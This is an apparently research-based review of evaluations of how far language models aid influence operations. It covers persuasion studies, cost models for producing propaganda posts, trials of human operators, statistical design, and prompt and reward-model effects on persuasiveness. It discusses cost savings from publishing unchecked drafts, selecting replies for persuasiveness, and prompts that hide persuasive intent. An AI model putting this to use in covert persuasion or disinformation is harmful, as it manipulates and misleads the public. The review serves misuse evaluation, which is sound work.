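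The 12 results behind this average varied a lot, and about 76% of that variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. If AI leads by eight points in one study and trails by eight in another, the average is zero, but that is no reason to expect a tie in the next study.

The two findings are compatible because they come from different kinds of comparison. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching in May 2025, and five of their 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old by then. In seven of the 12, participants read a single fixed message, so the models could not answer objections or add information over several exchanges, which is where Hackenburg and colleagues found most of the AI's advantage. The studies also measured different outcomes. Some measured changes in opinion, one counted how often people followed advice, and one asked only how effective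 a message seemed. The near-zero average is a fair summary of those studies, but a weak predictor of how a 2026 model would do in a long conversation.

Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the variation by analysing the type of model, the subject and the format together. In that analysis, single messages did much worse than conversations. The GPT-3 family also came out as more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe and suggests that 12 results were too few for this kind of analysis. The researchers advise considerable caution about the analysis.

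The average also depends on which studies a reviewer includes. In *AutoSynthesis*, Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026), two of whom had worked on the earlier review, used an automated system that finds papers and pools their results to study much the same question. The system included eight studies, five of which the earlier review had used, and found an average of 0.143 in AI's favour, with a 95% range from 0.059 to 0.226. One of the three new studies measured which messages people preferred, not which persuaded them, and the earlier review's lead author judged it irrelevant. Taherinezhad and colleagues call the two averages similar because they differ by only 0.12, but the earlier review found no significant difference, while the new one found a clear advantage for AI.

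### Cost as the outcome

AI might also help an operation by making its posts cheaper to produce, even if they are no more persuasive. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) models this saving for short social media posts.

The calculation starts with a writer who earns a wage *w* per hour and writes *L* posts in that time, so each post costs *w/L*. With a language model, the same worker prompts it, reads the drafts and keeps the good ones. Checking a draft is *α* times as fast as writing a post, which brings the labour cost down to *w/(αL)* per draft. The operator also pays the model's running cost, *IC*, for each draft. If only a proportion *p* of the drafts is usable, he has to pay for 1/*p* drafts to get one post. The model therefore saves money when

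(w/(αL) + IC) ÷ p < w/L

Running costs are usually tiny compared with wages, so this condition is roughly *α* > 1/*p*. If checking a draft is six times as fast as writing one, the model is worth using if more than about one in six of its drafts is usable.

Musser had little evidence for some of these quantities and used wide ranges:

| Quantity | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Wage per hour (*w*) | $1.41 to $9.53 | Job advertisements and press reports on the Internet Research Agency and a firm apparently linked to it |
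| Posts written per hour (*L*) | 5 to 25 | The same kinds of report |
| Speed of checking relative to writing (*α*) | 2 to 10 | Studies of programmers who use AI suggestions |
| Running cost per draft (*IC*) | $0.0006 to $0.024 | 2023 prices, for posts of about 40 tokens |

A token is a small unit of text, often part of a word, and developers charge by the number of tokens. Musser drew 10,000 random combinations from these ranges. On average, the model became worthwhile once 25% of its drafts were usable, with a 95% range of 12% to 51%. If 75% were usable, an operator would save about $3 million over ten million posts, though the saving could range from $430,000 to $9.4 million. The break-even point depends mostly on how fast people can check drafts. Musser had to take that figure from programming, where a worker can often run the code to see whether a suggestion works.

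The case of ten million posts can be recalculated with current prices. In September 2026, OpenAI charged software developers $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million tokens of output for GPT-6 Sol. Its rate card for large business customers lists the same prices for the newer GPT-6.2 Sol. Suppose each draft needs 500 tokens of instructions and 500 of output, which allows for some reasoning before the post. The running cost per draft is $0.001 + $0.005, or $0.006. The table below keeps Musser's midpoints for the other quantities: a wage of $5.47, 15 posts an hour and checking six times as fast as writing. It also assumes that 75% of drafts are usable, except in the last row, where the operator publishes everything.

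| | Running cost per draft | Cost per post | Cost of ten million posts | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | none | $0.365 | $3.65 million | none |
| 2023 prices, with checking | $0.01 | $0.094 | $0.94 million | $2.7 million |
| 2026 prices, with checking | $0.006 | $0.089 | $0.89 million | $2.8 million |
| Free model, with checking | $0 | $0.081 | $0.81 million | $2.8 million |
| 2026 prices, no checking | $0.006 | $0.006 | $0.06 million | $3.6 million |

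Cheaper models barely change the result, because about nine-tenths of the remaining cost is the wages of the person who checks the drafts. The operator saves much more by publishing drafts unchecked. In 2023, Musser thought most campaigns would still want human checking, except those meant only to distract, where the quality of individual posts hardly matters. An evaluator updating the cost model should therefore measure how many unchecked drafts from a current model are good enough to publish.

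The choice of baseline affects estimates of cost as well as persuasion. Musser also considered an operator who can choose between a company's model, which the company monitors for misuse, and a free model that is 90% as reliable. If both produce usable posts more than half the time, even ideal monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of ten million posts before the operator switches to the free model. The company's model therefore saves him less than $250,000 compared with the free one, but it could save him millions compared with writing the posts by hand.

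### When writing was never the bottleneck

A saving on text matters less if text was a small part of the budget. Suppose an operation spends $10 million a year, of which $1 million pays for writing. A model that cuts the writing bill by 75% saves $750,000, or 7.5% of the total. The operator could spend that money on more accounts or advertising, but the effect would depend on the price of accounts and how quickly platforms remove them, and the cost model includes neither. Musser acknowledges that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than producing the content. Managers may not want the saving if their department's standing depends on how many people it employs.

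The cost model can also underestimate what AI is worth. It treats a usable AI post and a human one as equally good, yet stilted phrasing and repeated text have often exposed foreign operations. A team that writes badly in its target language might pay for a language model even if doing so saved nothing on wages.

*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that AI will help most where it relaxes limits on production for actors with less capacity, while lasting changes in public opinion at scale will remain difficult. A small group with a few trusted accounts and nobody to write for them is one such actor. For a large operation, an evaluator can ask what it would do with twice as much text. If its accounts already post as often as they can without attracting the platform's attention, the operation couldn't use the extra posts and would only save on wages.

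## Recruiting operators whose skill varies

The same model can save one team a great deal of work and another almost none, because the operator still has to judge what an audience will believe, tell the model what to write, choose among its drafts and correct the ones he keeps. If local people call their hospital by its old name, an operator who knows this can put it in the prompt, while one who doesn't may publish a draft that no resident would have written. An evaluator measuring uplift therefore has to recruit people as well as choose a model, and her result will depend on whom she recruits.

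### GPT-3 and its human editors

Researchers recognised early that the operator matters. In *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021), CSET tested GPT-3, which OpenAI had unveiled the year before, as one half of a "human-machine team". A person wrote the prompt, GPT-3 produced text, and a person could then select or edit it.

The teams attempted six tasks. GPT-3 excelled at writing varied short messages on a theme, such as climate change denial, with little human help. It also did well at developing a story from a headline, and further training on examples made it more consistent. It was reasonably good at rewriting news articles with a different slant, though this test was small. It easily imitated the style of the QAnon conspiracy theory, but the researchers could not tell how potential followers would respond. In the fifth task, a team took only minutes to write credible messages aimed at particular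 religious or racial groups. *AI Writes False News Remarkably Well With Little Human Input* (Dunhill, 2021) reports that the researchers tested the sixth task, persuasion, in a survey of 1,171 Americans. The share who opposed sanctions on China doubled after respondents read five short messages written by GPT-3 and selected by people.

These results show that a team with GPT-3 could produce usable material, but not how much GPT-3 helped, because the researchers did not randomly assign comparable teams to do the same tasks without it. CSET concluded that the model could help people write disinformation on a much greater scale than before. That was plausible, given how fast GPT-3 wrote, but nobody had measured how much the same people would have written by hand in the same time. The survey result also depended on both GPT-3's writing and the judgement of whoever selected the five messages,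 since someone with worse judgement might have picked five that changed few minds.

CSET considered its study's findings a low-end estimate, since a real adversary would have more resources and fewer scruples. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) quotes Ben Buchanan, who co-wrote the study and expected operators to try many variants of a message and "see what sticks". CSET also imagined senior managers reviewing a model's output directly instead of supervising teams of writers.

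*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) added a comparison with real propaganda. The researchers took six articles from covert campaigns that probably had Iranian or Russian state backing, and had GPT-3 write three articles on each of the same topics. Each prompt contained a sentence or two from the original article to give the main point, and three propaganda articles on other subjects to set the style. In December 2021 the researchers asked 8,221 American adults whether they agreed with each article's main claim, for instance that most US drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians. Each person answered about two topics after reading an article and about the other four without reading one.

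| What respondents had read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3 articles, all 18 | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, without two that missed the main claim | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles from an edited prompt | 46.4% |
| GPT-3 articles from an edited prompt, best of three on each topic | 52.7% |

When people discarded the two articles that missed the point, agreement rose by about two points. When they edited the prompt, it rose by about three. In both cases, the remaining gap between GPT-3 and the original propaganda was not statistically significant. With an edited prompt and the best of three articles, agreement was 5.3 points higher for GPT-3 than for the original.

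The last figure probably overstates what an operator could achieve. The researchers identified the best article on each topic from the survey results, which an operator would not have when deciding what to publish. Chance also inflates the top score. If three articles are equally persuasive and 400 people read each, the highest-scoring one will beat their average by about two points through chance. An operator could run a survey before publishing, but that takes time and money.

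The effect of the edited prompt is also hard to interpret. The researchers corrected the language of the example articles, as a fluent English speaker might, and replaced the excerpt from the original with their own summary of its main claim. Respondents rated their agreement with that summary, so some of the three-point gain may come from the article matching the survey question more closely. Goldstein and colleagues recognised that their method might favour GPT-3 and also asked about credibility and writing style. GPT-3's articles did at least as well as the originals on both.

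The experiment is good evidence that GPT-3's articles could compete with real propaganda. But the researchers did all the prompting and selecting themselves, so it didn't measure how results vary from one operator to another. They also didn't measure how long the work took with and without GPT-3.

### Why judgement matters more when drafts are cheap

A simple calculation shows how much can depend on the person who chooses. Suppose the persuasiveness of a model's drafts follows a bell curve, and an operator picks the draft that he thinks is best. His average gain over a random draft, in standard deviations, is

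gain = *r* × *e(n)*

where *r* is the correlation between his estimates and the drafts' true persuasiveness, and *e(n)* is how far the best of *n* drafts lies above the average. For three drafts *e(n)* is 0.85, and for ten it is 1.54.

An operator with good judgement, whose *r* is 0.6, gains 0.51 standard deviations by choosing among three drafts and 0.92 by choosing among ten. For an operator whose *r* is 0.1, the gains are 0.08 and 0.15 respectively. The model gives both of them ten drafts at almost no cost, but only the first gains much from the extra seven. The second may still benefit more from the model overall, if the model's average draft is far better than anything he could write himself.

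### Designing a trial of operators

A trial that measures operators' uplift needs people who can stand in for propagandists, and the right substitutes depend on the operation. Advertising copywriters could represent a hired firm, and people writing in their second language could represent a foreign team. The best substitutes are often too expensive. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed had used law students in a study of legal work because practising lawyers cost too much.

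Professional background can affect the outcome even when everyone has AI. In *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work* (2025), people made marketing campaigns with an AI assistant, and those with more marketing skills still got better results. AI alone produced high-quality campaigns, but they were less creative than the ones people made with its help. A trial that used randomly chosen online workers instead of marketers could therefore underestimate what a professional firm would achieve.

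The rest of the design could follow a trial at a university debating competition in Spain. *When GenAI increases inequality* (Roldán-Monés, 2024) tested whether ChatGPT helped 142 students prepare for short one-on-one debates on economic policy. The trial took place in March and April 2023, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 and fewer than half of the students had tried it.

Everyone first debated without AI, which measured their skill before the trial. Roldán-Monés then randomly assigned half the students to use ChatGPT and gave them 20 minutes of training from an experienced user. The other half could use the internet but no AI tools. Working in separate rooms, both groups had 45 minutes to prepare for three debates while six people watched for cheating. Three judges, who were former champions or debating teachers and knew nothing about the experiment, scored a recording of each debate. The five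 best students in each group won €100 vouchers, so those without ChatGPT did not compete with its users for a prize.

A trial of influence operators could follow the same steps, with written messages in place of debates. Measuring skill first lets the evaluator pair people of similar ability and randomly give one member of each pair the model, so that neither group ends up with most of the talented writers. In the debate study, only the ChatGPT group received training, while the control group took a break, so the measured effect includes the lesson as well as the tool. Some of the lesson may have been useful advice on preparing a debate, which could also have helped the control group. An evaluator can avoid this problem by giving both groups the same lesson on persuasive writing, then teaching one group to use the model and the other to use a search engine.

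The time limit determines which benefits the trial can detect. Suppose everyone has to write 25 messages, and the AI group finishes in one hour while the control group needs four. Comparing only the messages would miss the three hours saved. If everyone instead works for four hours and submits as much as they like, the AI group might hand in 100 ordinary messages and the control group 25 careful ones. The control group would then score higher on average quality, although a real operation might prefer the 100 messages. The evaluator needs to record the time and the number of messages as well as their quality.

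The people who score the messages should not know which group wrote them. The writers will know which group they are in, because they can see whether they have a chatbot. Paskov and colleagues warn that participants' expectations may therefore affect the results. Someone who believes the model is very capable may try harder with it or stop checking its output.

### What experienced researchers have learned

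Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 experts, who had met several of these difficulties in practice. One of the most important was variation in participants' experience with AI. One expert, who worked at an AI company, expected little uplift for a complete novice but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning. The experts suggested testing people's AI skills before the trial, balancing the groups on those skills, or training everyone to a common level. Training everyone makes the groups easier to compare, but the trial then no longer measures what untrained people would gain.

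The model can also change during a trial. An expert preparing a cybersecurity study found that a publicly available model had begun refusing more requests, and the earlier version was no longer available. If everyone switches to the new version on the same day, the comparison between groups remains fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. The experts wanted developers to keep fixed versions available throughout a study. An evaluator can also avoid unannounced updates by running an openly available model on her own computers, though it may be weaker than the model she wants to test.

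To stop the control group from using AI, the experts suggested lending participants restricted laptops, blocking websites or scheduling the two groups at different times. Some proposed an amnesty after the trial, in which people could admit to cheating without losing their pay, so that researchers could exclude their data. But if the weakest writers are the most likely to cheat, excluding them raises the control group's average and makes the model look less useful. Prizes encourage effort but also give the control group a reason to cheat.

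Detailed logs help with many of these problems. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 100 people to write an essay with or without a chatbot built into the study, and recorded everything the AI group asked the chatbot. Evaluators can use such records to see who ignored the model, who copied its first answer and who requested ten versions.

Very few trials of this kind concern influence. Seven of the 16 studies discussed in the interviews examined worst-case misuse. Paskov and colleagues list biology, software engineering, cybersecurity, medicine and social science among the subjects, but do not mention influence operations. Three of the studies will probably never be published, for security or commercial reasons, so developers may know somewhat more than is public.

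The closest large study is about ordinary people's opinions. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 2,939 British writers produce political paragraphs with and without AI. In the main study, each writer first wrote a paragraph unaided. A model then produced another from the writer's rating of the issue, a list of reasons or the finished paragraph. The writers could edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion, but they edited it only 23% of the time, and most edits were minor.

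In a later experiment, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with political proposals before and after reading some of these paragraphs. The AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale. This advantage was 2.87 points where AI had greatly changed how the writer came across, and was not detectable where AI had changed this only slightly.

This is evidence that AI can make writing slightly more persuasive even when people barely edit it. It is weaker evidence about propagandists, who have to defend a position they may not hold, often while pretending to be someone else. The writers also had no stake in whether readers changed their minds. An operator whose pay depended on results might edit much more.

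*Generative propaganda* compared the persuasiveness of articles that a real state-backed operation published on its website before and after it adopted AI. The study observed real operators, which no trial can do, but those operators chose when to adopt AI. If they also hired better editors that month, the measured change in persuasiveness would include the editors' effect as well as the AI's.

### Whether novices or experts gain more

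In the debating trial, ChatGPT raised students' scores by an average of 2.2%, or 0.15 standard deviations, which was too small to distinguish from chance. But the students who had done best in the first round gained 5.2%, or 0.47 standard deviations, while the bottom half gained nothing. Students on merit scholarships also benefited more than the others.

ChatGPT made little difference on average. That average would be a poor forecast for an organisation that hires only strong debaters, and too optimistic for one that takes whoever volunteers.

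Many studies of simpler work have found the opposite pattern. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that AI narrowed the gap between weak and strong workers in routine writing, programming and classification, but favoured the more skilled on open-ended tasks. The review also describes an exception among the simpler tasks, an experiment with 349 Korean undergraduates in which ChatGPT lowered average scores on a mathematics task and harmed the weakest students most.

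Roldán-Monés suggests that the difference depends on whether people can copy the answer. A weak writer can paste in a good press release from the model, but a debater has to choose among the model's arguments, remember them and respond to an opponent, so a weak debater gets less from them than a strong one.

Influence operations include both kinds of work. Writing 200 short comments that repeat a theme is close to copying, so AI would probably help novices most. Running an invented persona for months, and answering suspicious questions from people who know the town, is closer to debating. A trial of short comments could find that AI makes novices nearly as good as experts, but an evaluator would be wrong to assume the same about running a persona.

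The way researchers measure skill can create a false pattern. Röttger and colleagues found that AI changed weaker writing most. People whose own paragraphs put them at the tenth percentile for seeming confident came across as 18.3 points more confident with AI, compared with 2.6 points for those at the ninetieth. But the study used the same paragraph to classify each writer and to compare against the AI's version. Some people at the bottom had written an unusually poor paragraph or drawn harsh readers, and a second attempt would have scored higher even without AI, an effect called regression to the mean. Researchers can avoid this by giving a separate writing test before the trial, because bad luck in the test does not carry over into the comparison.

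A test with a low maximum score can also hide experts' gains. If experts already average 4.8 out of 5 for credibility, the model can raise their average by at most 0.2 points, while novices who start at 3 can gain up to 2.

Even with good measures, a trial needs many participants to show that novices and experts benefit differently. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants. A trial of that size, divided equally between two groups and with one score per person, has an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.53 standard deviations. If half of each group are novices and half are experts, the gap between the novices' gain and the experts' gain would have to be twice as large, about 1.07 standard deviations, for the same chance of detection.

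### Five disinformers in a game

Researchers can learn what operators do with a model by watching people act as operators. *Sword and Shield* (Lim, Shi and colleagues, 2025) adapted the party game Werewolf, in which players try to identify a hidden enemy. Twenty-five people, in groups of five, discussed contentious issues in Singapore on a simulated forum. Each group had one "disinformer", one moderator and three ordinary users. The disinformer had to push an assigned view and post at least one falsehood in each of four rounds. After every round, the players voted on who the disinformer was, and each member of the winning side received about two dollars.

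All 25 players had a chatbot that ran on an openly available model without safety restrictions. The disinformers most often asked it for advice on how to play their role (27% of their requests). They also asked for background information (20%) and accurate facts (18%), which they could twist or mix with lies. A test that examined only the posts the chatbot wrote would miss much of this help.

The operators' skill mattered in unexpected ways. One disinformer found the chatbot's fake news too exaggerated to be believed and wrote his own. Another asked for a statistic to distort and received a life expectancy of 8.0 years for men and 8.5 for women. This disinformer changed the year to make the statistic false, but accidentally corrected the life expectancies too and posted the accurate figures.

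Lim and colleagues report that the three disinformers who carefully edited the chatbot's output attracted fewer suspicious votes than the two who used it unedited. Their groups correctly identified the careful editors in one round out of 12 and the other two in four rounds out of eight, with a tie in one more. This comparison calls for caution because nearly all of the latter rounds involved one player, whose posts were off topic and struck others as xenophobic. The other player who used unedited text was caught only once, as was one of the careful editors.

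Other players' behaviour also affected the votes. In one group, a player repeatedly claimed to be the disinformer, which distracted everyone from the real one. In another, the players agreed to take turns being accused so that they could share the prize money.

Because every player had a chatbot, the game can't show whether AI made the disinformers more successful. Avoiding suspicion is also different from persuading people. Players' opinions moved towards the disinformer's position in only three of eight cases, and by at most one point on a seven-point scale. The study is most useful as a guide to what the logs should record in a larger trial.

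### Counting operators instead of messages

A trial can produce thousands of messages and still provide little information, because messages by the same person resemble each other. A witty writer will probably be witty in all 25 of her messages. If the model group happens to include several such writers, all their messages will raise the group's average.

Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, which shows how much the resemblance reduces the value of the sample:

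design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of messages per operator and *ρ* is the correlation between the scores of two messages by the same operator. Suppose each group has 20 operators who write 25 messages each, and *ρ* is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.3, or 8.2. The 500 messages in each group therefore provide about as much information as 61 independent messages (500 ÷ 8.2).

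The smallest difference that the trial has an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, is

smallest detectable difference = 2.8 × √(2 ÷ effective messages per group)

in standard deviations of the message scores. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance. With 61 effective messages the answer is about 0.51. An evaluator who treated all 500 messages as independent would get 0.18 and would greatly overestimate the precision of her trial.

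| Operators per group | Messages each | Total per group | Effective messages | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25 | 500 | 61 | 0.51 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 64 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 25 | 1,000 | 122 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 135 | 0.34 |

Doubling the number of messages per operator barely reduces the smallest detectable difference. Even with unlimited messages, it would not fall below about 0.49, because the trial would still have only 20 operators in each group. Doubling the number of operators reduces it to 0.36. Fifty operators writing ten messages each would reduce it slightly further, and readers would have half as many messages to score.

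Suppose message scores have a standard deviation of ten points on a 100-point scale. If the model improves messages by three points, the trial with 20 operators per group will fail to detect the improvement about 62% of the time. A finding of "no significant uplift" from such a trial would be weak evidence that the model is harmless.

The same principle applies when the operators are AI systems. *IO Factory* (2026) simulates influence campaigns with 10,000 artificial citizens and 1,000 artificial operators, but bases its statistics on 13 matched pairs of simulation runs rather than individual citizens or posts. Citizens in the same run influence each other, so their responses are not independent.

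The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, and the evaluator should estimate it in a pilot study. It depends partly on how she scores the messages. In Röttger and colleagues' analysis of their readers' ratings, differences between writers explained less of the variation than differences between readers did. If a single reader scores each message, much of the score reflects that reader's taste, and the correlation between one writer's messages may be as low as 0.05. Averaging many readers' scores removes most of that noise, so the writer's skill accounts for a larger share of the remaining variation and the correlation rises.

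Measuring operators' skill beforehand can help an evaluator detect smaller differences, almost as much as recruiting more people would. If an earlier writing test explains half of the variation between operators, and the evaluator adjusts for it, the smallest detectable difference with 20 operators per group falls from 0.51 to about 0.37. Giving 40 people a one-hour test is also much cheaper than finding another 40 copywriters.

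She could also have every operator write some messages with the model and some without, so that each person serves as their own comparison. This removes most of the variation in talent, but an operator who has just seen ten good arguments from the model may reuse them when he writes alone, which would make the uplift look smaller than it is. Röttger and colleagues avoided this by having everyone write unaided first, but the writers had then already thought the issue through by the time they edited the AI's version. Giving each operator different topics for the two conditions, and randomly choosing which condition comes first, reduces both problems, although operators would still carry over general lessons about persuasion.

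## Prompts, model versions and refusals

Two equally skilled operators, or two evaluators, can get different results from the same model because they set it up differently. Evaluators always test a model together with the prompt that instructs it, any tools it can use, such as web search, and settings such as maximum reply length. In the experiments with champion debaters, limits on length and speed removed the AI's lead of about four points.

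A model's name doesn't fully identify it either, because developers update models without renaming them. An experiment from spring 2025 tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The version from August 2024 moved participants' opinions by 8.6 points on a 100-point scale, while the version from March 2025 moved them by 11.8.

### What prompts, training and size each add

That comparison comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the researchers who tested the debaters. Its three experiments, run between December 2024 and May 2025, collected 76,977 sets of answers from 42,357 British adults, many of whom took part more than once. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 political positions. Participants rated a position before and after the conversation, as in the experiments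 with debaters. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

The researchers randomly chose one of eight prompts for most conversations. The basic prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as possible. Six others each described a technique, and the last described all six and let the model choose.

| Prompt | Instruction to the model | Opinion shift, compared with the basic prompt |
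|---|---|---|
| Information | Present many facts and much evidence | +2.29 points |
| All techniques | Use any of the six techniques, or none | +1.37 |
| Debate | Use rhetorical elements from parliamentary debates | +1.26 |
| Norms | Show that other people agree | +0.04 |
| Storytelling | Share personal experiences | −0.02 |
| Moral reframing | Appeal to the listener's own moral values | −0.78 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the listener's views before arguing | −1.53 |

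Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.45 points. In total, the basic prompt moved opinions by 8.34 points and the information prompt by 10.60, or 27% more. An evaluator who had used only deep canvassing, a technique borrowed from door-to-door campaigners, would have concluded that the same models were much less persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried two kinds of further training. Training openly available models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations collected by then made no clear difference. The other method used a "reward model", a second AI system that had learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model selected the highest-scoring one to show the participant, as an operator might pick the best of several drafts.

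Selecting replies with the reward model added 2.3 points on average for the openly available models. The smallest of them, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from 5.9 points to 9.0, about level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For models that companies had already trained extensively, the gain was only about 0.6 points. The researchers suggest that these models' replies may vary less, which would leave less difference between the replies to select from.

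They conclude that even groups with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems this way. Such groups could manage the computing, but training the reward model also took tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. A state could afford to collect these, while a small group would probably have to wait for someone else to publish a reward model.

Model size had a modest effect on persuasiveness. Across all the models, ten times as much computing power in the initial training was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. Size and persuasiveness had no reliable relationship among the companies' models. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size and differed only in their later training, yet the gap in persuasiveness between them was larger than the gain predicted from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

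The more persuasive set-ups were often less accurate. Another model with web search checked the factual claims in the persuasive messages, and its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. It rated 81% of all claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it rated 78% of claims as accurate with the other prompts and 62% with the information prompt. The reward model slightly reduced accuracy in the openly available models.

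The false claims may not have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A comparison of all the set-ups gives better evidence. Those with more false claims were not more persuasive once the researchers allowed for the total number of claims. A model that makes 25 claims in nine minutes may simply get more of them wrong. Evaluators should still measure persuasion and accuracy under the same prompt, because scores from different prompts don't describe any one set-up an operator could use.

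### The same prompt on newer models

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) used the information prompt again with seven newer models and found no overall advantage, although the prompt had looked like an obvious choice for later tests.

They ran two experiments with 19,145 people in total, on whether to raise the American minimum wage to $15 an hour and whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower college fees reserved for a state's residents. In the first experiment, in August 2025, the models argued for the lower fees and against the higher minimum wage. In the second, in November, they argued against whatever view the participant already held. Half the conversations used a plain prompt that gave no advice on how to persuade, and half used the information prompt. The main outcome was the share of people who ended up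 on the model's side, compared with a control group that watched an unrelated video or, in some cases, saw a blank page. An effect of 0.171 means that about 17 more people in every hundred ended up on the model's side than in the control group.

| | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.185 | 0.192 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.164 | 0.182 |
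| GPT-4.1 | 0.171 | 0.127 |
| Grok 4 | 0.148 | 0.156 |
| **Second experiment** | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.174 | 0.203 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.159 | 0.136 |
| GPT-5 | 0.204 | 0.110 |
| Grok 4 | 0.104 | 0.137 |

The drop for GPT-4.1 is hard to attribute to chance, but the small gains for the other three models in the first experiment could well be noise. GPT-5 did worse with the information prompt on both issues, whichever side it argued.

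When the results for both prompts are combined, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect in the second experiment, at 0.187, followed by GPT-5 at 0.156, Gemini 3 at 0.147 and Grok 4 at 0.118. This ranking depends on the prompt. GPT-5 was the most persuasive of the four with the plain prompt and the least persuasive with the information prompt. Chen and colleagues describe the combined ranking as stable because it hardly changed from one issue to the other.

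The first experiment also tested an alternative to AI, a 43-second video in which a person argued for the lower college fees. The video's effect was 0.135, compared with an average of 0.203 for the models. A similar video about the minimum wage failed to play, so the researchers estimated its effect from an earlier study, adjusting for differences between the two groups of participants. This gave effects of 0.059 for the video and 0.136 for the models.

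These comparisons are useful for a campaign deciding what to spend money on, but they involve only one advertisement per issue, and a better advertisement might have closed the gap. The conversations could also last more than eight minutes, which a voter at home might not sit through.

### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how Chen and colleagues scored the answers. Their main measure doesn't count a move from "strongly disagree" to "disagree", while the 100-point scale in the earlier study would have captured it. On their full five-point scale, which they also report, the information prompt did better than the plain one for Claude, Gemini and Grok in both experiments, and worse only for OpenAI's models. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash's effect rose from 0.48 to 0.60 of a scale point, while GPT-4.1's fell from 0.59 to 0.50.

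The results for OpenAI's models remain puzzling, because the information prompt worked especially well for GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o in the earlier study. Chen and colleagues say they can only speculate about why the results differ, but suggest it may be because they tested different models. They also point out that Lin and colleagues measured the value of facts by forbidding models to use them, which may have made those models worse in other ways. This can't explain the conflict with Hackenburg and colleagues, who added facts with the same prompt that Chen and colleagues copied.

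The wording of the prompts may have mattered more. The plain prompt asked for concise replies without formatting. The information prompt did not, and it also told the model to hide its aim of persuading, so the comparison tests several differences at once. GPT-5 was by far the wordiest model in the second experiment, with a median of 1,096 words per conversation against 562 to 769 for the others, and people may have tired of it when the prompt didn't ask for concise replies. A technical fault lost the GPT-4.1 conversations, so nobody can check whether the same thing happened with that model. A cleaner test would give both prompts identical instructions about length, format and disclosure.

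Chen and colleagues looked for explanations in what the models wrote. With the plain prompt, GPT-5 was the most likely to urge people to act, for instance by contacting their representative, and it did this less with the information prompt. Opinions shifted more in conversations with more of these appeals. The researchers warn against reading this as cause and effect. A chatbot may instead suggest writing to a politician because the other person has just agreed with it.

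The choice of issues may also have mattered. Most Americans have heard the arguments about the minimum wage, so they would find little new in a model's text. The earlier study offers slight support for this. The information prompt added 1.4 points in its first round, which covered ten prominent issues, and between 2.1 and 2.8 points in later rounds with hundreds of issues, though the models also changed between those rounds.

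An evaluator can't settle this from the published results, and she doesn't need to, because developers have since released successors to all of these models. The best prompt for one model may be a poor choice for the next, so she has to compare prompts again for each new model.

### Picking the winner among several prompts

Trying many prompts brings a test closer to what a determined operator could achieve. But it also introduces selection error, because chance inflates the top score, as with the best of three GPT-3 articles.

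Suppose eight prompts are equally good and each moves opinions by exactly 8 points. The evaluator tries each on 200 people, and her estimates have a standard error of 1.2 points, meaning that they typically miss the truth by about that much. On average, the highest estimate will overstate the effect by

overstatement = standard error × *e(n)*

where *e(n)* is again how far the best of *n* random draws lies above the average. For eight prompts *e(n)* is 1.42, so the overstatement is about 1.7 points. The evaluator would report a winning prompt that moves opinions by 9.7 points, although it is no better than the other seven. With 20 prompts she would overstate the effect by 2.2 points, and with 50 by 2.7. If some prompts really are better than others, the error is usually smaller, but it doesn't disappear.

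This can make a new model look more dangerous than an old one when it isn't. If a team tries 20 prompts on the new model and reuses a single prompt on the old one, the new model will appear about two points more persuasive even if the two are identical.

The remedy is to test the winning prompt again on new participants and report only the second result, because the luck that helped it win does not carry over to them. In the example, a retest with 800 people would give 8 points on average, with a standard error of 0.6. Averaging the two results would bring back some of the overestimate.

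Hackenburg and colleagues' results probably include an example of selection error. In their first round of conversations, the debate prompt ranked first, 1.97 points ahead of the basic prompt, and the information prompt ranked second, 1.41 points ahead. If they had stopped there, they would have recommended the debate prompt. In later rounds, the debate prompt's advantage over the basic prompt was 1.11, 0.72 and 1.16 points, and the information prompt ranked first each time. The new models and issues may explain some of that decline, but selection error would also make a first-place prompt's advantage shrink in later rounds.

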